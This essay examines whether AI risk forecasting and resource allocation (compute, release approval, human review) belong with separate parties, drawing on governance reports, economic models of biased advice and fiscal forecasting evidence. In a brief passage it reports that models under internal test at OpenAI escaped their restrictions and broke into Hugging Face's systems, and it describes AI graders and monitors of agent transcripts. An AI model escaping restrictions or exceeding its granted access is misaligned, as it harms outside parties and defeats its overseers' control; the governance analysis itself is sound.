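# Separating the forecasting role from the allocating role in AI oversight

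## Who forecasts and who allocates in AI oversight

AI oversight means deciding what AI companies and their systems may do, and checking what they have done. Companies do much of it themselves, and governments and a few independent organisations do the rest. Much of this work involves allocating things in short supply, such as computing power, permission to release a new model, and the time of people who can review what an AI system has been doing. Whoever allocates these usually wants to know first how dangerous the system is, so the decision depends on a forecast of risk.

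AI oversight involves two roles, each filled by a person or a body. The forecaster estimates how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, and the allocator decides who gets the scarce resource. Leading AI companies usually fill both roles themselves. Each company estimates the danger from its own models and explains its decisions in a risk report, and it also makes those decisions.

Supporters of giving the forecasting and allocating roles to different parties argue that anyone who wants a particular decision is poorly suited to produce the forecast that triggers it. Opponents argue that the people who build a system know it best, and that a forecaster far from the decision may answer late or answer the wrong question.

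### Three scarce resources

Compute means the specialised chips used to train and run AI models, and time on those chips. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips free next month, and its head of research must split them between training a new model and testing the current one for dangerous abilities. A forecast that the current model is harmless leaves more chips for training. Outsiders rarely see these choices. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists compute allocation among the non-public matters that auditors should be able to examine.

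Release approval is permission to put a model into use, as when an executive decides whether customers get a finished model. It is scarce only in that someone can withhold it. Approval matters for use inside the company too, because a model can do damage before any customer uses it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recounts how models under internal test at OpenAI escaped their restrictions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

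Human review is the time people spend checking what an AI system did. Companies now run AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own and leave more records than any staff could read. In one method that Charnock and colleagues describe, AI graders score many of these records while people inspect a smaller sample. A reviewer with time for 200 records out of 100,000 might read the 200 that the grader scored as most suspicious. The grader is the forecaster here, and if it scores a record too low, the reviewer reads other records instead.

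The three resources require different things from a forecast. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, concluded that setting a risk threshold may call for cautious, upper-bound estimates, whereas a rough sense of direction can be enough for setting priorities. Release approval usually depends on the level of risk, while dividing chips or reading time often depends only on the ranking. A forecaster who halves every estimate leaves the ranking of suspicious records unchanged, but may well bring a model's estimated risk below the threshold for release.

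Forecasting also requires chips and experts' time, so an allocator who controls those affects how good the forecast can be. According to a summary by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the French institute for AI evaluation, INESIA, advises evaluators who are short of time, compute, access and expertise to first determine what is relevant to the decision.

### From a forecast to a decision

Suppose that releasing a model now rather than later is worth $50 million, and that a catastrophe would cost $10 billion. On average, release pays only if the expected loss is smaller than the gain:

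p × $10 billion < $50 million, which means p < 0.5%.

Here p is the probability that releasing now causes a catastrophe that waiting would have avoided. A danger that would be the same on either date cancels out.

Suppose a company believes the probability is 1%. The expected loss is then $100 million, twice the gain, so under the rule the company should wait. If it reports 0.4% instead, the expected loss on paper is $40 million, release appears to be worth $10 million net, and the company releases the model. An inspector who checked only for compliance with the rule would find no violation, but by the company's own belief the release loses $50 million on average.

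The company could have reached the same result by arguing that a catastrophe would cost less than $5 billion, or that an early release was worth more than $100 million. Outsiders can check those claims against damage estimates and sales figures, but the probability is harder to check. Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody can test a model of catastrophic AI risk against past catastrophes, since there have been none, and that small changes in the assumptions can shift the result a great deal. For example, the forecaster might have built the 1% from three steps that must all happen, with chances of 20%, 20% and 25%. Lowering those chances to 15%, 15% and 18% reduces the product to 0.4%, though none of the three changes looks outrageous by itself. The person making them may not notice a pattern, which is why the term "motivated forecasting" covers any forecast bent toward a conclusion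 the forecaster wants, knowingly or not.

Real decisions seldom come with all the numbers needed for the arithmetic above. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a process that starts with questions about what could go wrong, how likely it is and how severe it would be. Those questions lead to tests with thresholds, and the results inform choices such as whether to deploy or block a system, how much autonomy to give it, and whether to send a case to human review. The process does not quantify the harm from delay or disaster. Forecasts are also often expressed in words instead of numbers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (AI systems acting on aims their makers did not intend) in high-stakes settings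 as "very low" in February 2026 and later raised it to "low". A rating like that can inform a judgement, but it cannot be used in the arithmetic because "low" might mean either 1% or 0.4%.

### Conceptual and institutional separation

The cheaper remedy is conceptual separation, which keeps the risk estimate and the decision as separate written steps, even if one body does both. Safety regulators call these steps risk assessment and risk management. The company in the example would first write down its 1% estimate and the evidence for it. It would then consider the $50 million, the $10 billion and the rule in a second document. It could still release the model, but somebody would have to sign a statement accepting a risk twice the company's own limit.

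The chain in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* blurs the two roles by listing "What is unacceptable?" among the questions for risk assessment, next to the question of likelihood. The forecaster estimates how likely a harm is, but the allocator decides whether it is acceptable, because that depends on what one would give up to avoid it. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) separate the roles more clearly in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. They discuss licensed outside bodies that would assess AI systems, and they want lawmakers to define which risks call for an assessment. Regulators, courts, insurers and buyers would act on the assessors' findings, which would be "evidence, not verdicts".

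Institutional separation goes further by having different organisations estimate the risk and make the decision. The company in the example would no longer produce the estimate on which its release depends.

Either kind of separation can exist without the other. A company that scrupulously keeps forecasting and allocation in two documents has only the conceptual kind, because its forecasters still know about the 0.5% threshold and who would like their estimate to fall below it. An outside laboratory that reports only "safe" is organisationally separate, but its answer mixes a probability with an opinion about how much risk is tolerable.

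### Degrees of separation

Most arrangements fit somewhere in this table.

| Arrangement | Who forecasts | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| One person does both | An executive | The same executive |
| Separate teams under one boss | The company's risk team | The company's leaders |
| An outside reviewer checks the forecast | The company, with comments from the reviewer | The company's leaders |
| An outside body makes the forecast | The outside body | The company's leaders |
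| An outside body also makes the decision | The outside body | The same outside body |

Large AI companies tend to divide the work between teams. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry association, describes a typical process in which internal teams assess first what a model can do and then how well the safeguards hold. Outsiders confirm or supplement this work where appropriate. At Microsoft, the capability assessments go to the executives responsible for AI governance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded Microsoft's published safety policy and gave it 0% on designating people to challenge management on risk, because the policy mentions none. Anthropic also keeps both forecasting and allocation in-house. Different people may hold the two roles in such a company, but whoever runs the company can overrule the forecaster or reassign them.

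An outside reviewer is an independent organisation that checks a company's risk report or makes its own assessment. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report about the automation of AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* draws on five unpublished passages, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and the company's answers to more than two dozen questions. METR wrote one version of its review about the text it first received and another to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make. So a reviewer with no say over releases can apparently still get a company to change its forecast, or at least the wording.

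METR has also written its own assessment, the *Frontier Risk Report*. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied non-public information for the report and let METR publish without their approval. Some participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe, however, wanted developers to be responsible for building at least the baseline risk model, with outsiders free to validate, challenge or extend it.

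In the United States, drug companies run clinical trials and pay fees toward the review of the results, and an outside body, the Food and Drug Administration, decides whether the product is safe. Kalkar and colleagues hold up this arrangement as a model for funding. It moves both forecasting and allocating from the company to the agency, which may have its own reasons to skew a forecast, such as fear of blame. Making oversight more independent of the company can therefore make the two roles less separate from each other.

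### Five features for judging an arrangement

An organisation chart shows less about a reviewer's independence than it seems to. An outside reviewer may be less free than an employee whose job the board protects, if the company chooses and pays the reviewer and edits their reports. Kalkar and colleagues make a related criticism of AI evaluation as a whole, that it can look formally independent and still run largely on the developers' terms. Five questions help to identify those terms.

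- Who appoints the forecaster? Outside evaluations of AI models mostly happen when a company opts in or commissions them, according to Kalkar and colleagues. Anthropic has itself proposed legislation under which evaluators would go through a rating and assignment system, so that companies could not shop for the most lenient one, as The Decoder reports.
- Who pays, and for what? Kalkar and colleagues would have companies pay compulsory fees into a common fund, and an administrator independent of those companies would pay the evaluators for completing agreed stages of work. A favourable finding would earn them nothing extra. Nor would a longer list of faults.
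- What may the forecaster see? Charnock and colleagues recommend the same access that employees doing similar risk work have. METR and Redwood Research, another research group, did not get that far when they investigated the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI's offices: they could not query the model involved. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on a four-level scale, from heavy reliance on what the company provides up to the ability to rule out serious deception by it. In January 2026 they judged the top two levels not yet feasible.
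- Who may edit or publish? Companies usually want a redaction right, the power to remove confidential material from an outside reviewer's publication, and the width of that right matters a great deal. OpenAI's terms for the Hugging Face investigation let it cut any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the scope and terms. Charnock and colleagues would limit cuts to narrowly defined sensitive material and have the reviewer state whether a cut affects the conclusions.
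- Must the allocator respond? In March 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic as an embedded evaluator, an outside reviewer working inside a company with access close to an employee's, and looked for holes in its monitoring of its own AI agents. Anthropic fixed one bug less than 24 hours after METR identified it. Yet METR's public account, Charnock and colleagues observe, describes no procedure for the case in which Anthropic had declined to act. They want developers to publish which recommendations they will adopt, and to explain why they reject any important ones. Under a duty like that, a company that received an outside estimate of 1% and released its model anyway would owe the public a written reason.

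## How control over the decision distorts the forecast

A forecaster with a stake in the decision can distort the forecast in several ways, only some of which involve lying. A remedy that catches deliberate lies may not correct an honest estimate that happens to suit the forecaster, so it helps to know how each kind of distortion works.

### Shading the estimate toward a threshold

The company in the earlier release example lowered its estimate from 1% to 0.4% to get under its 0.5% limit, although it believed the release would do more harm than good on average. The most likely reason is that others would bear much of the loss. Suppose only $2 billion of the $10 billion cost of a catastrophe would fall on the company. A release worth $50 million then benefits the company whenever the probability of catastrophe is below 2.5%. The company therefore has a reason to understate its estimate if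 the true figure is between 0.5% and 2.5%, since a lower estimate would already meet the limit and a higher one would make the company prefer to wait.

If forecasters shade their estimates to stay under a limit, many estimates should fall slightly below it and very few slightly above it. Finance ministries forecast the deficits that their own budgets must keep within limits, and they have produced enough forecasts for outsiders to look for this pattern. AI companies have published too few risk reports for outsiders to do the same.

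### Believing the convenient estimate

Many people who skew a forecast do not know they are doing it. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, use the term "moral seduction" for the way conflicts of interest compromise professionals without their knowing it.

Some of the clearest evidence comes from mock lawsuits, which Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues used in *Self-Serving Assessments of Fairness and Pretrial Bargaining* (1993). In a later version, *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of people the file of a Texas case in which an injured motorcyclist had sued a driver for $100,000. They randomly assigned one person in each pair to play the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Each person privately guessed what a judge would award, with a bonus for a close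 guess, and then the pair tried to settle while legal costs reduced their money.

When the players knew their side before they read the file, the plaintiffs' guesses averaged about $18,500 higher than the defendants', and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their side only after reading, the gap was about $7,000 and 6% of pairs failed to settle. Everyone had the same file and the same reason to guess accurately. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, conclude that the bias comes from selective evaluation of information, which would explain why it matters whether people know their side while they read. They also found that bargainers can learn to partly correct for the bias. In one experiment, asking players to list the weaknesses of their own case cut the share of failed negotiations from 35% to 4%.

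A company's risk team normally reads test results knowing which model is due for release. The team could copy the mock-lawsuit remedy by having analysts grade the results without knowing whether the release candidate or an older model produced them. This would not require a separate organisation, though it might be awkward to arrange.

Professional training offers some protection at best. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms five accounting problems with no clear answer. Half read that the company had hired them, and half that they were working for an outside investor. The auditors working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. The gap is modest, but a line of text was enough to produce it. The auditors were also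 probably on their guard, because the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice.

The researchers also varied whether auditors worked out the right accounting for themselves before or after judging the company's version. The order made no detectable difference. This is discouraging for conceptual separation, at least in the simple form of writing the estimate before the decision, because the auditors knew from the start whom they were working for.

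In a second experiment, Moore and colleagues divided 112 paid volunteers into groups of four, made up of a buyer and a seller of a fictional company and an agent advising each of them. After giving public advice, the agents privately wrote down what they thought the company was worth. They earned a bonus if they came within $3 million of an expert panel's figure, which was $14 million. Sellers' agents averaged $17.6 million and buyers' agents $9.8 million. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their figure by only $0.13 million, so they could hardly have corrected for it.

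Some agents received a fixed fee and others a share of the gains, but the difference in pay had no significant effect on the private valuations. A third experiment paid every agent a fixed fee and varied how well agents knew their clients. Agents who never met the client leaned toward the client's side by $1.4 million, compared with $3.5 million for the rest, though with so few people this difference could be chance. The volunteers were mostly in their twenties and had no professional reputation to lose. Still, the results suggest that paying an outside reviewer a flat fee will not make them neutral if they still think of the AI company as a client.

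### Choosing what to test and when to stop

A forecaster can also mislead while reporting only true results. Suppose a model gives dangerous answers to 2% of requests. The company tests it with 50 requests, and the model passes if none of the answers is dangerous. It has a 36% chance of passing. Now suppose the company makes a small, ineffective change after each failure and runs the test up to five times in total. The chance of at least one pass rises to 90%. A risk report that describes only the final run would be accurate but would leave out the earlier failures.

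Who makes the decision also affects what an expert chooses to learn. In Deimen and Szalay (2017), an expert who makes the decision learns whatever helps them choose their own favourite action. An expert who has to persuade someone else knows that the listener will discount such one-sided knowledge, so in some settings they gather information that is equally useful to both. In those settings, the decision-maker does better by keeping the decision and listening to advice.

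An adviser can make a bad recommendation even when its interests are very close to the allocator's. Suppose a team must recommend one of several models for release, and the company's leaders can also release none. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) analyses this kind of choice, with an adviser who agrees with the decision-maker about everything except the value of choosing no project. To avoid a refusal, the adviser leans toward the project that looks better to the decision-maker, even when both would be better off with a different one.

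### Telling the boss what the boss expects

Forecasts usually pass through several subordinates before they reach an allocator. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) showed how a firm can create yes-men without wanting them. A manager who cannot measure the quality of an analyst's work has to judge it subjectively, in practice by comparing it with the manager's own opinion. An analyst whose pay depends on that comparison gains by guessing the manager's opinion and shifting the report toward it. For example, an analyst whose evidence points to a 3% risk, but who suspects that the head of research believes 1%, might report 2%. The report then sounds like an independent opinion to the head of research, although it partly reflects their own.

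Prendergast argues that the pressure to conform comes from the firm's need to make people work hard, and that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay to get honesty. Ewerhart and Schmitz, in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, reply that a well-designed contract can secure both effort and honesty. They may be right in principle, but many firms still rate their staff by a manager's judgement, so the problem is probably common.

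Colleagues can have a similar effect without pressure from a boss. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) models organisations whose members choose how to interpret and remember bad news. In the model, denial spreads when one person's denial worsens everyone else's prospects, because the truth then becomes more painful to face. An analyst whose savings are in company shares and who cannot stop a risky release is in roughly that position.

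Splitting forecasting and allocation between two teams under one boss does little to reduce these distortions, because both teams still need to please that boss and hold the same shares.

### How much an interested expert can convey

An allocator who knows what the forecaster wants can discount the forecast. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) is the standard analysis of how much information still gets through. It applies when the allocator makes the decision but depends on an insider for the facts.

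Suppose the risk from a system can be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The expert knows the risk and the allocator does not. The allocator chooses a level of precaution, also from 0 to 1, and wants it to equal the risk. The expert wants it to be 0.05 below the risk. Each loses the square of the distance between the precaution chosen and the one they wanted, so doubling the distance quadruples the loss. The expert can say anything without penalty, and nobody can check it.

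Exact reports cannot stay credible here. If the allocator believed them, an expert who saw a risk of 0.60 would report 0.55 to get the precaution they wanted. The allocator would learn to add 0.05 to every report, the expert would respond by subtracting 0.10, and so on. Vague reports can stay credible, because an expert with only a few words to choose from may find that the dishonest word would change the precaution by more than they want.

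The boundary between "low" and "medium" holds only if an expert who sees a risk exactly on it finds the allocator's two responses equally good. The allocator responds to each word with the middle of the range it covers, so the two midpoints must lie equally far on either side of the expert's preferred level, which is 0.05 below the boundary. The "low" range must therefore be wider than the "medium" range by four times this bias, or 0.20. The "medium" range must be wider than the "high" range by the same amount. The three ranges then have widths w + 0.40, w + 0.20 and w, which add up to 1 if w is about 0.13. Four ranges would need at least 1.20 in total, so at most three can fit.

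| Message | Risks it covers | Precaution the allocator chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Medium | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.70 |
| High | 0.87 to 1 | 0.93 |

An expert who sees 0.60 wants a precaution of 0.55. Saying "medium" produces 0.70, which is 0.15 too high, but saying "low" would produce 0.27, which is 0.28 too low. The expert truthfully says "medium" because the result is closer to 0.55.

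Reports of low risk are the least informative. "Low" covers more than half the scale, while "high", which the expert does not want to say, covers a range only 0.13 wide. An allocator should therefore learn much more when a company admits to a serious danger than when it describes a danger as low, even if the company uses its words consistently.

Three messages is the best case, because there is always another stable outcome in which the expert's messages carry no information and the allocator ignores them. Wolitzky (2024) notes this in *Lecture 4*, part of an MIT course, and also cites later theoretical work that gives some support for expecting the most informative outcome. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found incorrect statements in the original proof and replaced the proof, but the theorem still holds.

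### The case for letting the expert decide

The main objection to role separation comes from comparing this outcome with a simpler one in which the allocator hands the decision to the expert. The economist Wouter Dessein made the comparison in 2002 and found that, as long as the expert's interests are close enough to the decision-maker's, handing over the decision beats asking for advice. Ottaviani (2000), in *The Economics of Advice*, works it out for evenly spread risks. (His expert leans upward, but the arithmetic is the same in the other direction.)

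With a bias of 0.05, an allocator who relies on the three messages loses about 0.016 on average. An allocator who lets the expert decide always gets 0.05 too little precaution and loses 0.05 squared, or 0.0025. An allocator with no information does best to choose 0.5 every time and loses 0.083 on average. Taking the decision away from the expert while still relying on the expert's reports therefore makes the average loss more than six times as large. Letting the expert decide works better because the expert uses everything they know and errs only by a small, constant amount, while the allocator's decisions are right on average but very coarse.

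Ottaviani's formulas give the allocator's average loss for other sizes of bias too.

| Expert's bias | Most messages possible | Relying on reports | Letting the expert decide | Letting the expert decide, with a floor | No forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.083 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 | 0.083 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.0087 | 0.083 |
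| 0.20 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 | 0.083 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 | 0.083 |

When the bias is 0.25 or more, the expert cannot convey any information. Letting the expert decide is still better than ignoring the expert until the bias reaches about 0.29.

The floor is a minimum level of precaution that the expert must take whatever they believe. The best floor here equals the bias. It reduces the loss only slightly when the bias is small, but by more than a quarter when the bias is 0.20. A rule that every AI company must apply certain safeguards, even if its own forecast is reassuring, would work similarly. The allocator can set the floor well only if it knows roughly how biased the expert is.

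If an honest, unbiased outsider's typical error is e, an allocator who follows the outsider loses about e squared. The outsider's typical error must be below 0.05 to do better than letting an insider with a bias of 0.05 decide, but only below about 0.13 to do better than relying on the same insider's reports. Somebody who knows nothing about the system has a typical error of 0.29. An unbiased outsider therefore helps only if the outsider's ignorance causes a smaller loss than the insider's bias, so access to the company's systems and records matters as much as independence.

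Even an allocator who keeps the decision may have less control than it appears. Aybas and Callander (2023), in *Efficient Cheap Talk in Complex Environments*, found that when there are many possible actions and much is unknown, an expert's advice can lead to exactly the action the expert would have chosen with full authority. An official who has the formal power to refuse a release, but cannot work out the alternatives, might end up doing what the company prefers.

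### Where the model fails for catastrophic risk

Dessein's objection is strongest when errors in both directions are equally harmful. In a catastrophe, too little precaution usually does far more harm than too much. Suppose it causes k times the loss for an error of the same size, and the expert still chooses 0.05 too little. The loss from letting the expert decide is then k × 0.0025, which grows without limit as k grows. An allocator with no forecast can keep the loss below one third, however large k is, by choosing a high level of precaution for every system. Letting the expert decide is therefore worse once k passes about 111. However, the allocator's approach has a serious drawback, because by then it treats every system as if its risk were about 0.91.

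Risks are also unlikely to be spread evenly, since most AI systems may be close to harmless and a few extremely dangerous. Deimen and Szalay (2024), in *Communication in the Shadow of Catastrophe*, found that as extreme cases become more likely in this way, handing the decision to the expert becomes more attractive compared with asking for advice. This seems to strengthen the case against separation, but that depends on who the expert is. In their model, the expert wants the response to match the danger, while the decision-maker, who also has to pay for any change of plan, wants to adjust only part of the way.

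Deimen and Szalay use the example of the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, which had a catastrophic blowout in 2010. Experts had suggested significant changes to the drilling procedures, but the changes would have caused delay, and BP largely kept to its plan. It used 6 centralizers, devices that hold the pipe in the middle of the well, instead of 16. In an AI company, delay usually hurts the people who want to release the model. Deimen and Szalay's result therefore favours giving the decision to safety staff who are not hurt by delay, rather than leaving it with the executives who are.

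Release approval raises a further problem for the objection, because the only choices are often yes and no. In *Accept or Reject?*, Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2014) found that for such decisions, informative advice leads to the same outcome as letting the expert decide. If the expert is too biased for the advice to convey anything, keeping the decision is strictly better than delegating it.

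A numerical example in their basic set-up shows why. Suppose 60% of models are safe, and releasing a dangerous one does three times as much harm as releasing a safe one does good. With no other information, an allocator would refuse them all, because release is worthwhile only if a model has at least a 75% chance of being safe. The company scores its evidence on each model from 0 to 1, and safe models tend to score higher. An allocator who could see the scores would release models above 0.67. But the company also gets a private benefit from each safe release, equal to the shared benefit, so it recommends every model above 0.50. The allocator still follows the recommendations, because 82% of the recommended models are safe. It would have rejected some of them if it had seen their scores, but the recommendation alone doesn't identify which.

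Garfagnini and colleagues also found that when the allocator has some independent information about the project, keeping the decision and taking advice is better than delegating it. An outside reviewer who knows less than the company could therefore still improve a release decision. This finding is much more encouraging for role separation than the result for precautions that vary by degrees. Garfagnini and colleagues add that Ottaviani showed that advice is better than delegation even in Crawford and Sobel's setting when the allocator is uncertain about the expert's bias.

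The model also assumes that every reader is suspicious. Some readers of a public risk report take it at face value, and the company cannot address them separately. Ottaviani found that an expert in this position can shade every report by the bias divided by the share of trusting readers. With a bias of 0.05 and half the readers trusting, reports come out 0.10 too low. If only one reader in ten is trusting, they come out 0.50 too low. Suspicious readers who know the bias can work out the true figure, but trusting readers accept the understated one. Making most readers more sceptical can therefore leave the remaining trusting readers worse off.

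Some of what a company reports can be checked. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts models in which people can freely claim anything with models in which they can withhold evidence but cannot falsify it. Risk reports contain both such claims and such evidence. An outsider with access could rerun a test, but could not rerun a judgement that the remaining danger is small. If readers know which tests the company was supposed to run, they can also treat a missing result as a bad sign, which makes withholding less attractive.

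### Setting interests against each other

In all of these models, somebody already has the evidence or gathers it alone. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, give a reason to divide the work of gathering it. They consider an organisation that must make a decision on which the evidence may point either way, and that can reward its investigators only according to that decision.

Suppose a search for evidence of danger and a search for evidence of safety each have a 40% chance of finding something. A finding on only one side changes the decision, and findings on both sides cancel out. A single investigator who is paid for changing the decision raises the chance of payment from 0 to 40% with the first search. The second search raises it only to 48%, so the investigator may well skip it. Two advocates, each paid when the decision goes their way, both have more reason to search, because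 each one's search raises their own chance of payment from 0 to 24% if the other also searches. However, advocates have a reason to hide evidence that helps the other side, so this arrangement works best when the opponent can find that evidence independently.

Dewatripont and Tirole argue that neutrality can leave people with little reason to look hard. AI companies already have plenty of people who gain from a release, so on this argument they lack somebody who gains from a justified delay. The proposal by Kalkar and colleagues is in tension with this argument, because their evaluator is meant to be neutral and would earn nothing extra for finding more faults.

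In *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, Laffont and Martimort (1999) studied regulators whom a company might win over with favours. A regulator who knows everything about a company can offer it complete silence in return. If two regulators each know only a part, neither can promise as much, and each has to deal with the company without knowing what the other has found. This makes them harder to capture, and the government can spend less on rewarding honesty. The protection weakens if the two regulators coordinate. It also comes from dividing information, which is different from separating a forecast from a decision. Giving one agency a company's test records and another its incident reports would be closer to what they studied than giving the forecast to an evaluator and the decision to a minister.

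## Budget and infrastructure forecasts made by those who spend

Finance ministries usually both forecast and allocate. They predict how much tax will come in and how large the deficit will be, and their ministers then decide how much to spend. The results arrive within a few years, so outsiders can check the forecasts against them. Promoters of railways and bridges also tend to estimate the costs of projects they want to build, and they have left a similar record of estimates and results.

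### Official forecasts in 33 countries

*Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (Frankel, 2011) compares official forecasts from 33 countries with actual outcomes. Twenty-six of the countries are European, largely because the European Union's Stability and Growth Pact requires its members to publish such forecasts. The pact also limits each member's budget deficit to 3% of GDP.

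On average, budgets turned out worse than forecast by 0.2% of GDP one year ahead, 0.8% two years ahead and 1.5% three years ahead. Officials also overestimated economic growth, by 0.4, 1.1 and 1.8 percentage points over the same horizons. Each percentage point by which growth fell short of the forecast worsened the budget by about half a percent of GDP, so optimism about growth would account for about 0.9 points of the 1.5-point budget error at three years.

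The governments' forecasts were too optimistic on average, and more so in booms. Any forecaster makes larger errors further ahead, but honest errors should fall in both directions and roughly cancel out over many countries and years. British and American three-year forecasts were too optimistic by around 3% of GDP, about the size of the two countries' actual deficits, which means both governments kept forecasting that their deficits would disappear. Forecasts in Canada, New Zealand and South Africa were too pessimistic on average.

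Some of the optimism may be deliberate and fairly innocent. Frankel notes that a budget forecast can also serve as a target, which ministers set ambitiously because they know spending tends to slip. This fails to keep forecasts separate from targets, but it doesn't require self-deception.

Two-year-ahead forecasts from countries under the euro area's deficit rule were more optimistic than those from other countries by 0.9% of GDP. The differences at one and three years were smaller and could be due to chance.

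### How a limit can move the forecast instead of the policy

Suppose a government expects a deficit of 3.6% of GDP next year and wants to show 2.9%. It could cut spending or raise taxes by 0.7% of GDP, which voters would notice immediately. It could also add 1.4 percentage points to its growth forecast, which by Frankel's ratio would lower the forecast deficit by the same amount. Raising the forecast has no political consequences until the results arrive, and then the government can blame the shortfall on the economy. As Frankel points out, nobody can prove what an unbiased growth forecast would have been.

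Rules that allow larger deficits in recessions make more economic sense, but they don't remove the problem. The government also has to estimate how much of its deficit is due to the recession, and it can bias that estimate too.

Frankel and Schreger (2013), in *Over-optimistic official forecasts and fiscal rules in the eurozone*, found the gap in forecasts that such shading should leave just above the 3% deficit limit. Before the 2008 financial crisis, only one two-year forecast by a euro government showed a deficit above 3%. Actual deficits had no such gap. Euro countries forecast breaches of the limit less often than other countries but committed them more often.

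The same study compared forecast errors in 17 European countries. It found that belonging to the euro area made no significant difference by itself, after controlling for the state of the economy and the current deficit. But euro-area governments that were already over the limit made more optimistic forecasts than similarly indebted governments outside the euro, by about 1.8% of GDP one year ahead and 2.2% two years ahead. So the rule seems to distort forecasts mainly when it constrains the government making them, and an AI company far below its own release threshold may likewise have little reason to bias its forecasts.

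The exact sizes are somewhat uncertain because only five of the 17 countries stayed outside the euro throughout, and the 2009 crisis hit several euro members especially hard.

### What private forecasters got wrong too

A recession that surprised everyone could make honest officials look biased. *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts* (Frankel and Schreger, 2016) controls for this by comparing official forecasts with the average forecast of private economists at about the same date. This comparison was possible for growth in 26 countries, but for budget balances in only 12.

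| Forecast | Average official optimism | Average private optimism |
|---|---|---|
| Budget balance, one year ahead | 0.34% of GDP | 0.08% of GDP |
| Budget balance, two years ahead | 1.06% of GDP | 0.58% of GDP |
| Growth, one year ahead | 0.47 points | 0.30 points |
| Growth, two years ahead | 1.24 points | 1.11 points |

The officials were more optimistic in every row, by margins unlikely to be due to chance. Private economists were also willing to forecast deficits above 3% for euro countries, so the gap in the official forecasts is hard to explain as an honest mistake.

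But the private economists were too optimistic as well. Using their forecasts two years ahead would have removed only about a tenth of the official error for growth, and nearly half for budget balances. Replacing a forecaster who has a stake in the outcome removes the part of the error that comes from that stake, which in these data was often the smaller part.

Private forecasts also helped identify over-optimism in official ones. Two years ahead, each additional 1% of GDP by which the official budget forecast exceeded the private one was associated with about 1.2% of GDP more over-optimism, though the relationship one year ahead was too uncertain to rely on. An allocator could therefore learn from a second, disinterested forecast without replacing the first forecaster.

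### Chile's expert panels

Chile's government gave outsiders only the estimates it was most tempted to distort. Since 2000, its budget target has adjusted for the state of the economy and the price of copper, the country's main export. When copper sells above its long-run price, the government must save the extra revenue. Because the government would like to believe that a high price is permanent, it has outsiders estimate the long-run price.

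The finance ministry appoints two panels of experts. Members of the first estimate the average copper price over the next ten years, and the ministry drops the highest and lowest answers and averages the rest. Members of the second forecast investment, productivity and the labour force, and the ministry uses their forecasts to calculate the economy's long-run trend. The government still sets the target, the taxes and the spending, and still makes its own forecasts for the coming year.

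Frankel credits the panels with ending the usual optimism in government forecasts. Chile's official one-year-ahead forecasts were too pessimistic on average, by 0.8 percentage points for growth and 1.4% of GDP for the budget, and they did not become more optimistic in booms. But those averages cover 1977 to 2009, and the panels did not exist for most of that period.

The smaller set of Chilean forecasts in Frankel and Schreger's 2016 comparison is less favorable. The official budget forecasts were too pessimistic by 0.86% of GDP and the private ones by 0.94%, so the ministry was no more cautious than outsiders. Its growth forecasts were 0.35 points too high, compared with 0.09 for private economists. The panels never produced the one-year growth forecast, so this error does not contradict the case for them, but it suggests that their influence was limited to the numbers they controlled.

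The better evidence is that Chile saved most of its copper revenue from the 2003 to 2008 boom, although this made the government very unpopular, and spent heavily when the recession came in 2009. Frankel suggests that a country copying Chile's model could legally protect panel members from dismissal.

### Whether independent bodies make forecasts better

Several European countries had independent fiscal institutions that published their own budget forecasts. Frankel and Schreger (2013) found that when a euro government was over the 3% deficit limit, having such an institution was associated with official forecasts that were less optimistic by 2.7% of GDP one year ahead and 2.8% two years ahead. No EU country was legally bound to use the independent forecast, so if the effect is real, publishing a competing forecast was enough to restrain the ministry's optimism.

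Independent bodies may not account for all of the apparent reduction in forecast bias. The researchers acknowledge that a country that cares about honest forecasts is more likely to create an independent body and less likely to bias its forecasts in the first place. They also lacked a history of each body's tasks, so they assumed that these had not changed since the body was created.

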